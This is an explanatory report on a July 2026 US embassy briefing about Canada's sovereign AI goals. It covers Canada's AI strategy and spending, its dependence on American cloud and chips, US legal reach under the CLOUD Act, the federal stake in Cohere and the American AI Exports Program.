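# The July 2026 US embassy briefing on Canada's sovereign AI goals and the two countries' differences on trust and safety

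## What the embassy said and when

In July 2026 the United States Embassy in Ottawa gave a policy briefing on artificial intelligence. The United States supports Canada's plans for sovereign AI and wants to work with Canada more, according to Global News' *U.S. says it supports Canada’s sovereign AI goals, wants more partnership*. Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run and govern AI on its own terms. Canada had made it a national goal seven weeks earlier in its AI for All strategy.

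The offer of support came from the supplier Canada wanted to depend on less. Canadians get much of their AI from American companies, and the federal government conceded in the strategy that its own operations "rely on infrastructure Canada does not own", as quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

Global News published Sean Boynton's story at 4:20 pm on Friday, 24 July. The headline paraphrases the American position, and a one-line summary below it says the briefing "exposed key differences" between the two countries, particularly on trust and safety. Neither line quotes the embassy, names an official, or gives the audience or date of the briefing, which could have taken place on the 24th or somewhat earlier.

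It is fairly certain that the embassy expressed support and asked for more partnership, since a reporter who got that wrong could expect a correction within hours. The claim that the briefing "exposed" differences is less certain because the verb is ambiguous. American officials may have criticized Canadian policy openly, in which case the differences are part of the US position. Or they may have described their own policy, and Boynton (or an editor, since editors often write these lines) compared it with Canada's and noticed the differences. Both readings fit the summary, but a Canadian minister would draw quite different conclusions from them.

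"Trust and safety" is also ambiguous. In the technology industry, the phrase names the department that handles abuse, fraud and harmful content. Governments use the two words for different things, so the US and Canada could agree on one and disagree on the other. Trust mostly concerns the people who use AI or are affected by it: their privacy, their children, online harm and whom they can hold responsible. Safety now means testing and controlling the dangerous abilities of the most capable systems.

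### The vocabulary

The AI stack is the layers of technology an AI service needs: chips, the data centres that hold them, cloud software, models, and the applications that customers see. A country can own some layers and rent the rest, so two governments can both favour sovereign AI and still disagree about what Canada should build.

The layers also tend to come bundled. At a panel described in Ivey Business School's *Securing Canada's AI Future* (2025), one speaker, Saxena, said there was an American stack and a Chinese stack, and that Europe intended to build a third. Another, Teja, warned that the United States might tie access to advanced chips to the use of American software, models or applications, which could displace Canadian AI firms.

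Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (the industry ministry, which also published AI for All), defines it as "the computational resources required for AI systems to perform tasks". The Canadian government's Compute Access Fund covers 50 cents of each dollar that some companies spend on compute, and 67 cents when the compute is Canadian, according to Koetsier in *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*.

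A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI* uses an older definition, "the largest models capable of the most applications", but size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, gave governments a striking example on 7 April 2026 when it announced its model Mythos. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company limited access to selected customers because Mythos could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Because newer models keep replacing older ones at the frontier, a rule about "frontier models" covers different products from one year to the next.

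### The people

Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and signalled a different approach to AI, according to rdnewsNOW's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). Canada's earlier attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had lapsed that January. After the Liberals won the April election, Carney made Evan Solomon the country's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Solomon opened a 30-day public consultation in September 2025, and more than 11,000 Canadians took part, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

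*Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, published by Unpublished, quotes Solomon, a former journalist, as saying that innovation sets the pace of technology but "adoption moves at the speed of trust". Solomon therefore treats trust as an economic matter as well as a moral one, because wary people and businesses will not buy the technology. Trust also comes first in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), whose first pillar is protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy.

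The American ambassador is Pete Hoekstra, a Republican who represented Michigan in Congress and chaired the House Intelligence Committee under George W. Bush. President Trump had been talking about annexing Canada, and at Hoekstra's confirmation hearing in March 2025 a senator asked whether the country was a sovereign state. Hoekstra agreed that it was, as Smith (2025) reported in *Next ambassador to Canada expects to be ‘tip of the spear’*. The July headline and summary do not mention the ambassador, so other staff may have prepared the briefing.

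### From the June strategy to the briefing

- 4 June 2026: Carney launched AI for All and called for "safe, reliable, and sovereign AI", in the official transcript, Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*.
- 10 June: The government released Bill C-34, a digital safety bill that would regulate AI chatbots. A privacy bill, C-36, followed five days later, according to Osler's *What Canada’s ambitious AI strategy means for business*.
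- 11 June: Hoekstra spoke up for partnership at a cross-border summit in Toronto. The day before, Trump had cast doubt on renewing CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, as CP24 reported in *‘We know how to work together’* (2026).
- Mid-June: Carney responded to new US restrictions on Anthropic's models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," the prime minister said, in Fortune's account.
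- 1 July: The United States declined to renew CUSMA for another 16 years, which set off a decade of annual reviews.
- 8 and 15 July: Canada signed AI memoranda with South Korea and then with Saudi Arabia. Both are in the news list of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Explore Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.
- 20 July: Hoekstra named AI as a field for partnership, in a talk in Edmonton.
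- 24 July: Global News published its story on the embassy briefing.

Ambassador Hoekstra came closest to giving the embassy's message himself in a talk at the Pacific Northwest Economic Forum in Edmonton, four days before the story. CP24's *Hoekstra says Canadians ‘don’t think very highly’ of U.S* (2026) reports that he described space, AI and nuclear energy as emerging industries in which the two countries could work together. In CP24's paraphrase, the partnership would come "sometime in the future", and only if both sides want it.

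Hoekstra also complained that "Canadians don't think very highly of the United States right now", which made a deal harder for politicians to reach. His description fits a recent poll noted by CP24, in which 35 per cent of Canadians called the United States a reliable trading partner, down from 83 per cent in a similar poll in 2022. The talk coincided with news of a new 50 per cent US tariff. Trust here has a third sense, one country's confidence in another, and the embassy has to deal with it if it wants more partnership in AI, whatever the two governments think about chatbots and privacy.

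### What a briefing can commit a government to

"Policy briefing" has no legal definition. Embassies use the term for a session at which officials explain their government's position to reporters, business people or host-country officials, and sometimes for the paper handed out there. Officials can use a briefing to inform their audience or to send a diplomatic signal. Nobody signs it, and the host government doesn't have to agree to its contents.

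This fits what ambassadors do. Mark Wiseman, Canada's ambassador in Washington, told parliamentarians that "my core responsibility is to manage our bilateral relationship", in testimony on openparliament.ca. Wiseman plays a part in the trade talks, but described the job as promoting Canada's interests and building relationships across the United States. Canada's chief trade negotiator is Janice Charette, according to Narcity's *Ambassador apologizes for English-only invite*. The United States divides the work similarly, with a trade representative who answers to the president.

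International law lets an ambassador do slightly more than that. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the head of an embassy may settle the wording of a treaty with the host country without showing special authority, but needs such authority to sign it. A government can also bind itself through a unilateral statement. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for a clear commitment and an intention to be bound by it. A statement such as "We support your goals" falls well short of that standard, even if a president makes it.

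Some of the instructions that US embassy staff work under are public. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department effort to sell complete American AI stacks abroad. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, Commerce planned to have its commercial officers and the State Department's diplomats build support for the program around the world. A briefing in Ottawa on AI partnership would be an ordinary part of that job.

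The July message is harder to reconcile with another instruction. On 25 February 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had told its diplomats to push back against foreign "data sovereignty" measures that it saw as barriers to American technology companies, as Potter (2026) recounts in *DIGITAL SOVEREIGNTY VS TRUMP*, a column for Canadian company directors. The two are compatible if "sovereign AI" means a Canadian industry that runs on American technology. According to North Capital Forum's *Securing the AI Stack at Home*, American leaders in Delhi described it in roughly those terms, as adopting the best technology available and building national capability on top of it. A headline alone is not enough to establish whether the embassy meant the same thing in July.

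A joint statement carries more weight than a briefing because two governments endorse the same text. Solomon and Norway's digital minister, Karianne Tung, met at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and their meeting led to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). Joint statements, like most memoranda of understanding, usually create no legal duties, but either government can later cite the shared text to the other. After a briefing, Canada could cite only the embassy's own words.

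An executive order has legal force only inside the United States. Federal agencies must act on it until a president changes or withdraws it or a court blocks it, and Canada has no say in any of this. Policy made by executive direction can also change quickly. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) pointed out that by 1 July the administration that was promoting American AI abroad had directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. No embassy could have promised Canadians that such a restriction wouldn't be imposed or repeated.

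Article 19.12 of CUSMA bars each country from requiring companies to use computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Other trade agreements allow exceptions to such a rule for a legitimate public purpose, but CUSMA does not. RBC (2025), the Canadian bank, concluded that this reduces Canada's ability to require local storage of citizens' data. The briefing doesn't change the article, and the three CUSMA governments would have to negotiate any change.

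Canada signed the first international treaty on AI in February 2025, joining the United States. A country takes on the treaty's full obligations only when it ratifies it. That same week, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation of AI while Trudeau called for countries to work together, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *U.S. claims AI for its own*.

Canadian ministers maintained their position after July. On 3 September Solomon said Canada would stick with its own AI rules, after the United States and large technology companies pressed the G20 countries not to regulate, according to a headline in The Logic. Carney told an investment summit on 15 September that arrangements with the United States work between "true partners that respect each other's traditions and sovereignty", according to AFP's *Canada remains 'most important partner' for US in 'key areas'*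 (2026). He was speaking about the relationship as a whole, not replying to the embassy. The next day, in Montreal, Solomon warned that if Canada failed to build AI at home it would have to rent it from its neighbours, as Reynolds (2026) reported in *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*. By early November Solomon was in Berlin, working on AI sovereignty with European partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

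## What Canada means by sovereign AI

Solomon's warning about renting AI from the neighbours states the goal in the language of a political speech. The written version, AI for All, does not define sovereign AI in a single sentence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada comes closest when it refers to nations that can "adopt, build, and govern AI on their own terms". On the same page, the ministry sets the weaker goal of infrastructure over which Canadians have "a meaningful degree of sovereign control". Much of the policy depends on how much control ministers consider meaningful.

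The strategy groups its six pillars in pairs. The two trust pillars are protecting Canadians from AI's harms, which includes the privacy and online safety bills, and forming alliances abroad. The two opportunity pillars are teaching Canadians to use AI and getting businesses and public services to adopt it. The government places only the remaining two under sovereignty. One is the "Canadian sovereign AI foundation" of compute, data and talent, and the other is helping Canadian AI companies grow large without leaving the country.

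The government justifies these plans by pointing to Canada's dependence on other countries. Canadian researchers train their models on foreign clouds, and companies keep sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions. Factories abroad make almost all of the advanced chips. Nearly 70 per cent of startups led by Canadians end up with their headquarters outside Canada. The ministry also worries that a foreign supplier could use foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other software, as leverage over government or defence users. Carney was blunter at the launch, saying that AI, like payment systems and supply chains, "could be weaponised against us", according to the transcript from the Prime Minister of Canada.

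The strategy still leaves a large role for American companies. The ministry cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and it expects hyperscalers, the giant and mostly American cloud companies, to supply much of it. It promises to keep welcoming their investment where Canadians clearly benefit. The government is also negotiating partnerships for large data centres that would provide 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 per cent of the estimated demand, and could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. Canada wants these to provide a "sovereign alternative" it can fall back on if the usual supplier becomes unavailable or unacceptable.

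### Build, partner, buy

Under the strategy's rule for choosing suppliers, Canada will build its "key sovereign capabilities" at home "whenever possible", and will partner with trusted allies or buy existing products "when appropriate". The ministry doesn't list the key capabilities, and the word "appropriate" gives purchasing officials wide discretion.

On the day of the launch, Carney described a stricter rule than the written one. Canada would build first and send its contracts to Canadian firms, partner with like-minded allies where it couldn't build, and buy from abroad "only after exhausting these options". A department would have to show that neither a Canadian firm nor an ally could do the job before it bought an American service, whereas the written rule would let it buy one because the service suited its needs. Neither version is law, so officials could follow either until the government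 writes one into its procurement rules.

The rule also leaves open where the United States belongs. The strategy's list of partnerships includes Germany, Norway, India and Qatar, but not the United States. Going by that list, American companies are suppliers, and buying is the last resort in Carney's order. When the embassy asks for "more partnership", it is in effect asking Canada to treat the United States as a partner rather than a supplier.

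### How much money, and how much of it is new

The government published no total in the strategy, so reporters worked out their own and got different answers. These are the main items, in Canadian dollars.

| Item | Amount | When the government announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund, expansion | $700 million | June 2026, on top of $300 million |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | June 2026 |
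| Regional AI Initiative, expansion | $500 million | June 2026, on top of $200 million |
| LIFT, financing for small firms that adopt AI | $500 million | April 2026 |
| AI Missions Program, health | $200 million | June 2026 |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | $130 million | June 2026 |
| Health Sector Data Space | $100 million | June 2026 |
| VITAL hospital data platform, expansion | $100 million | June 2026 |
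| Canadian AI Safety Institute, expansion | $50 million | June 2026, on top of $50 million |
| Creative Technology Program | $50 million | June 2026 |
| CanCode digital skills training | $30 million | April 2026 |
| Venture capital measures | $1.75 billion | Budget 2025 |
| Compute infrastructure and access | over $2 billion | mostly Budget 2024 |

The rows above the last two add up to $2.86 billion, the figure for new spending in iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026). But *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) traced LIFT and the CanCode renewal to April. Without those two, the total is $2.33 billion, which is the best estimate of new money and is in line with BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. The $1 billion in The Executive Brief's *Canada puts CA$1 billion behind sovereign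 AI to loosen America's grip* seems to include only two of the $500 million items. Adding the older spending in the last two rows to the $2.86 billion gives the $6.6 billion that iPhone in Canada reports for the whole plan.

Even $2.33 billion may be a little low. Carney spoke of nearly $350 million for the AI institutes, research and recruitment, but the strategy gives dollar figures for only $130 million of that.

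Some coverage also used a round figure of $2 billion, which can refer to different money. CFJC Today, a news site in Kamloops, British Columbia, used it for the older compute funding and noted that the strategy, despite its focus on sovereignty, has no new funding for compute infrastructure. The itemized list supports this, since the only items with new, specified funding under the "sovereign AI foundation" pillar are the two health-data projects. The $700 million for compute helps companies pay their compute bills, and on the fund's existing terms it covers half the cost even when the compute is foreign. Some of the money for what the government calls "affordable sovereign compute" could therefore go to American cloud providers.

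Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note for question period in Parliament, lists the earlier funding. The 2024 budget set aside $700 million to attract private data centres, $300 million for the original access fund and up to $1 billion for public computing, including $705 million for a supercomputer and $95 million for a secure government facility. The 2025 budget then proposed $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, of which $800 million was "already provisioned". The supercomputer and the secure facility also total $800 million, so the 2025 proposal probably includes that money and adds only about $126 million.

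### How dependent Canada is

The most quoted numbers come from RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026), which the bank published in June. Three US companies take around 85 per cent of Canadian spending on cloud infrastructure. Another three account for roughly 88 per cent of businesses' use of foundation models. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has about 80 to 90 per cent of the market for advanced AI chips.

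RBC gives no method for any of the three figures. It doesn't cite a source for each one, but lists links by topic at the end and warns that "not all sources may be precisely accurate". The figures are best read as estimates that RBC collected from elsewhere. The cloud figure is about Canada, the chip figure appears to describe the world market, and RBC doesn't specify whose businesses the model figure covers. RBC also has a business interest in the subject, as a partner and customer of Cohere, the Toronto company that builds Canada's best-known language models.

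Still, the government itself describes the country's AI data centres and clouds as largely foreign-owned and controlled. The size of the American share depends on the measure. American firms own nearly a third of Canada's 283 data centres, according to BetaKit's *AI minister won’t rule out American involvement in Canada’s “sovereign” cloud*. A third of the buildings and 85 per cent of the spending can both be right, because a hyperscaler's data centre is far larger than a typical one and a cloud company can rent space in a building that someone else owns.

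### Four kinds of control

People who call a service "sovereign" may mean any of four things. The first is data residency, or where the data are physically stored. The second is who owns the company, the building or the model. The third is legal reach, or whose courts and agencies can compel someone to hand over the data. The fourth is who can switch the service off, whether by suspending an account, revoking a licence or blocking the next shipment of chips.

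A service can be Canadian in one of these ways and foreign in the others. Residency is the easiest to arrange and advertise, but it does the least to make a service sovereign. The strategy's most demanding requirement is that infrastructure run under Canadian control and law, and not depend on anything that could be "restricted or withdrawn" whenever another country's government chose.

The question of legal reach involves the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails stored on its servers in Ireland. An order under the act works roughly as follows.

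1. American investigators in a criminal case go to a court. To read the contents of someone's emails or files they generally need a warrant, so a judge must find probable cause. For some account records, such as a subscriber's name and address, a subpoena is enough.
2. They serve the order on the provider. They don't need the customer's consent, or that of the country where the server stands.
3. The provider must produce any data it possesses or controls that the order covers, wherever it stores them. This applies to every provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a Canadian company that does enough business in the United States.
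4. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The act gives it a specific ground for doing so when the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with Washington. Canada and the United States opened talks on such an agreement in 2022. Without one, a provider has to fall back on a general argument that American courts should respect other countries' laws.
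5. If the order stands, the provider hands over the data. A court can forbid it to tell the customer.

Solomon has played down the danger. He told reporters in the autumn of 2025 that the act doesn't let the US government "just come in and grab your data", because "they need judicial warrants". That is broadly correct for the contents of files. But an American judge issues the warrant under American law, which is what Canadians worried about sovereignty object to. BetaKit also raised a second law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress amended in 2008 so that intelligence agencies could target foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person.

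Encryption offers some protection. The CLOUD Act doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt anything, so if the customer holds the only keys, the provider can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process its input in readable form, and whoever runs the machine may be able to see it.

The US government's power to suspend a service comes from export controls, sanctions and direct orders to companies, not from the CLOUD Act, which only lets investigators obtain data. The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June showed that the government would use this power on AI.

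### Three test cases

Three ordinary arrangements show how much depends on which kind of control a buyer cares about.

| | US-owned cloud with servers in Quebec | Canadian model on Nvidia chips, in a Canadian-owned data centre | American model in a Canadian-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the data in Canada? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless some flow back to the vendor |
| Who owns it? | An American company | Canadians, who bought the chips | Canadians own the building, Americans the model |
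| Can US law reach the data? | Yes | Mostly not | Depends on who runs the model |
| Can Washington switch it off? | Yes | Not at once, but it can block new chips | Yes, unless the operator holds its own copy |

Suppose a Montreal hospital rents space on an American company's servers in Quebec. The location matters because Quebec law restricts the transfer of health data out of the province, as RBC notes, and because Canadian courts can reach the servers. But the company must still answer a CLOUD Act order, and must stop serving foreigners if Washington tells it to. The arrangement therefore counts as sovereign by residency but fails the strategy's own standard on withdrawal, because Washington could have the service cut off even though the servers are in Quebec.

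A Canadian model running on Nvidia chips is much less exposed to the US government. Nvidia sells the hardware and doesn't normally hold the customer's data, so an order served on Nvidia would yield very little. The US government also can't easily repossess chips already installed in Canada. It can block the sale of new chips, or of the software updates that keep old ones useful, but the operator would fall behind over a few years, which leaves time to find another supplier if one exists. Every country that buys Nvidia's chips is in this position. Canada's strategy accepts it, and Canada has no plan to manufacture its own leading AI chips.

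Ottawa committed $240 million for Cohere to buy compute at a data centre that the US firm CoreWeave was building in Canada, The Logic reported. RBC says the centre is in Cambridge, Ontario, and that CoreWeave operates it. A federal program with "sovereign" in its name therefore helped to pay for a Canadian model on machines that an American company runs. Those machines have the same weaknesses as the hospital's servers in Quebec. RBC calls the questions about this "reasonable" but concludes that anything that makes Cohere more competitive probably leaves Canada better off. That is a fair argument about industrial policy, but CoreWeave is still subject to US orders.

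Cohere also sells models that customers can install on their own computers. A bank that does so keeps its data itself, so neither CoreWeave nor Cohere would have any of it to hand over if ordered to.

When an American model runs in a Canadian-owned data centre, Canadian control depends almost entirely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. If the vendor keeps control of the weights and operates the model remotely, it may be able to see the data, and it can withdraw the service when the US government tells it to. If the vendor has published the weights, a Canadian operator can download a copy and run it without anyone's permission. The US government could restrict later versions, but the copy would still work. This is one reason the strategy backs open-source AI, including for installation on an organization's own premises. By the strategy's test,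 an American model that Canadians can keep may therefore be more sovereign than a Canadian model on an American cloud.

### Whether American firms can take part

Solomon hasn't ruled out a role for American companies in Canada's sovereign cloud. Asked about it in the autumn of 2025, the minister replied that "there may be room for multiple players". He added that the government was still working out its definition of sovereignty, which had legal, operational, technical and political sides and had to include "making sure that you're not subjected to coercion". BetaKit noted that OpenAI and Google had both put themselves forward.

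The offer is attractive because OpenAI has some of the strongest models in the world and Canada wants far more data-centre capacity than it can pay for. In June, OpenAI praised the strategy for "helping all Canadians use AI safely", in a statement carried by CFJC Today. Many uses of AI, such as drafting a brochure or sorting public records, involve nothing a foreign government would want, and a Canadian office could manage without them for a month. RBC advises companies to decide for each workload whether to use a sovereign system, because such systems may cost more and perform worse.

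OpenAI can make promises about where its servers will be and who will work there, but not about what the US government will do. If sovereignty includes freedom from coercion, as Solomon wants, Canada can't rely on a US-run service as its fallback when the coercion comes from Washington. American firms still have a large place in the Canadian market, but their role in the sovereign part of it is doubtful. Prime Minister Carney seemed comfortable with such a split in June. Asked whether an alliance of democracies could offer a credible alternative to US big tech, he said this wasn't necessarily "a winner-take-all, or a challenge, strategy", BetaKit reported. He hoped for "critical mass" in a few areas, such as language models.

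A broader objection is that the push for sovereign AI misses the real issues, which are control over data and economic coercion. A Canadian company can misuse people's data as badly as an American one, and putting the data centre in Ontario doesn't prevent that, though privacy law might. A government that can put a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian goods can also coerce Canada without access to its servers.

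The objection about data is partly right, but even a good privacy law works only if Canada can enforce it against the company holding the data. If a foreign court can order that company to disclose what Canadian law protects, the company has to break one law or the other. The defence on coercion is that a threat to cut off a service is less useful when the country has a substitute. RBC defines sovereignty as "freedom from coercion", and asks which providers a country could replace under pressure. If Canadian hospitals and ministries could move to another model within days, Washington would gain little by threatening to cut them off. Canadian compute wouldn't protect exporters from tariffs, though, and the billions that Ottawa spends on AI can't also be spent helping them find other customers.

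### What Canada has built, and the stake in Cohere

Canada already has some domestic capacity. The large telephone company Telus opened a "Sovereign AI Factory" in Rimouski, Quebec, in 2025. Its rival Bell is investing more than $2 billion in AI data centres that use Nvidia hardware. Four smaller Canadian companies offer a joint cloud for government work. One of them, ThinkOn, describes itself as the only Canadian-owned cloud provider with federal approval for Protected B data, which is sensitive but unclassified. RBC sees this as evidence that the domestic industry is developing faster than most people think.

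The federal projects were further behind when the strategy came out. The access fund had awarded $66 million of its first $300 million, to 44 companies. The public supercomputer is targeted for 2031. A call for data centres of more than 100 megawatts had drawn over 160 proposals by February 2026. Officials were scoring them on seven criteria, including sovereignty. Hemmadi and Osman point out that 100 megawatts is more than the capacity of any existing data centre in Canada not owned by a US cloud giant. Ottawa was also in talks to back three Telus sites in British Columbia totalling 150 megawatts.

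Sites like these need customers, and the government has promised to be one, but its record isn't encouraging. In February 2024 it made deep cuts to its last program for buying from innovative Canadian firms, after departments kept missing their spending obligations. By June it had bought only small pilots and tests from Cohere.

The largest commitment came on 29 October 2026, when Carney announced that Ottawa would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. He made the announcement at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, according to Rieger's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). The sum is more than three times that of the Tech Growth Fund, which the government had set up in June to take stakes of this kind. Ottawa will pay in stages and Cohere will report regularly on its progress, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in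 Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). In return, the company is to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and, by 2030, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least $1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada.

The "in Canada" commitment covers residency, but the published terms don't require the new infrastructure to be Canadian-owned. Another data centre like the one in Cambridge could therefore apparently count towards the $1.7 billion.

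The investment also doesn't make Cohere purely Canadian. The German retail and technology company Schwarz Group is leading the financing round, and the other investors include Nvidia, which already supplies the chips. Cohere had also recently merged with a German AI firm, Aleph Alpha. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports more than 60 investors and some 300 customers. The chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called Cohere "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". Foreign investment is compatible with a strategy that puts partnering ahead of buying, and German ownership doesn't by itself subject Cohere to American court orders. But "Canadian" describes Cohere's legal home and workforce better than its owners.

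Cohere's funding round aims to raise $7 billion at a valuation of $35.7 billion, according to *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026). At that price, the full federal investment would buy roughly 4 per cent of the company, too little to block a sale or set the company's direction unless the contract gives Ottawa special rights. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have, and what would happen if someone bought the company or it broke its commitments. Another Conservative MP, Adam Chambers, welcomed Cohere's growth but wondered what gap public money was filling, given the size of Canada's pension funds and the interest from private investors.

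Some people in the industry had made a similar complaint before the strategy appeared. Shelby Austin, who runs the Canadian company Arteria AI, wanted Ottawa to "let the market decide who's going to be successful". Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist on the government's AI task force, thought in June that public stakes could work if Ottawa invested alongside experienced venture capital firms and didn't try to pick winners by itself. The Cohere deal follows the first half of that advice, since private investors are putting in most of the money. The answers to Lewis's questions are in the contract, but the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which negotiated it for the government, declined to disclose the terms.

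## What the United States means by supporting sovereign AI

Cohere comes close to the American idea of sovereign AI. It is a Canadian company that builds AI models, and an American company supplies its chips and invests in it. In the American account, a country becomes sovereign by adopting the best technology on the market, deciding for itself how to use it, and building a national industry on top. US officials add that the best technology is American. If they are right, promoting American exports is a way to support sovereign AI abroad, so the two goals don't conflict.

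### From export policy to sovereignty

The policy began as a way to promote exports. In July 2025 the White House released America's AI Action Plan, its strategy for winning what it sees as an AI race. The plan directed the Commerce Department to gather proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack AI export packages". Other agencies would then help arrange deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", according to the passage quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*.

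President Trump put this into effect on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order, which does not mention sovereignty, aims to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, to secure "continued technological dominance", and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

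American officials added that word within weeks. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy listed "AI sovereignty" among the benefits of American packages at a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in August 2025, and spoke of "sovereign AI ecosystems" at the UN Security Council in September. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, traces these statements and finds them ironic because many countries took up sovereign AI to rely less on the United States. Chavez, a former Google policy executive, counted roughly 40 government-backed projects in about 30 countries in 2024. By January 2026 there were nearly 130, in more than 50 countries.

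Under the order, the State Department must help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" rules on AI and data, and look for foreign regulations that put American products at a disadvantage. American diplomats who offer Canada help with sovereign AI must therefore also examine whether the Canadian rules meant to secure it disadvantage American products.

### What a package contains

The order created the American AI Exports Program, and the Commerce Department asked the public for advice on it in the Federal Register (2025) that October. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. A pre-set consortium is a team of companies that offers a standing package without needing a particular buyer. The team must cover all five layers below, although a customer can later choose to buy just some of them.

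| Layer | What it covers | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51 per cent of the value should be US content |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | Any firm not tied to a "country of concern", such as China |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owners that are at least 51 per cent American, with exceptions |
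| Security | Protection of the models and systems | Any firm not tied to a country of concern |
| Applications | Uses such as health care, finance or government | Any firm not tied to a country of concern |

Each consortium has an "anchor member" that submits the proposal and is responsible for it. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States. American subsidiaries of foreign companies don't qualify.

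The rules for models have two exceptions. An American firm can include a foreign model in a package if the model's developer is outside the countries of concern and has published its weights, and the American firm handles deployment, security and support. The second exception allows a "National Champion Enterprise", a foreign company, to supply the models or the largest share of the hardware. The Commerce Department grants this exception only in exceptional cases, when it decides that the company's participation serves the US national interest, and only for packages for the company's home country.

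Under the champion exception, Cohere could supply the models in an American package for Canada but not in one for Germany, even though it has merged with a German company and has a German lead investor. The exception would therefore do little to help Cohere sell abroad, which is how Ottawa most wants Canadian AI companies to grow. Canadian firms that sell data services, security or applications can join packages for any country.

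### How Commerce chooses, and what the winners get

The call for proposals opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. The secretary of commerce decides whether each proposal serves the national interest, after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. Compliance with the rules, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity are the criteria, which don't include how much control a foreign buyer would have.

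A winning package goes on a "menu" that American officials present to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get introductions and advocacy, quicker review of its export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The financial tools listed in the order are loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance, and feasibility studies. None of this is guaranteed under the call, and a designated package can still fail to get financing or an export licence.

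Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department published that figure on 6 July, less than three weeks before Global News reported on the Ottawa briefing. It did not announce the first winners until 16 November, so in July the embassy could promote the program but had no winning applications to show Canadians.

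The first group had 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). By then the department was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud platform, includes data tools from Informatica, and offers a choice of Salesforce's models or other companies' (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A government that chose it would presumably subscribe to most of these services rather than own them.

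A second route opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form around a single deal. They need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

### Canada's place in the program

Only American companies may lead the 33 groups, so none has a Canadian leader. It is unclear whether any group includes a Canadian company as an ordinary member. Cohere, the obvious candidate, made its models available on chips from the American company AMD in September 2025. In AMD's announcement, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst called the chips "a great option for sovereign AI initiatives in Canada and globally." The deal came about six months before the call for proposals, so it is evidence that Cohere's models would fit into an American package, but it doesn't show that they are in one.

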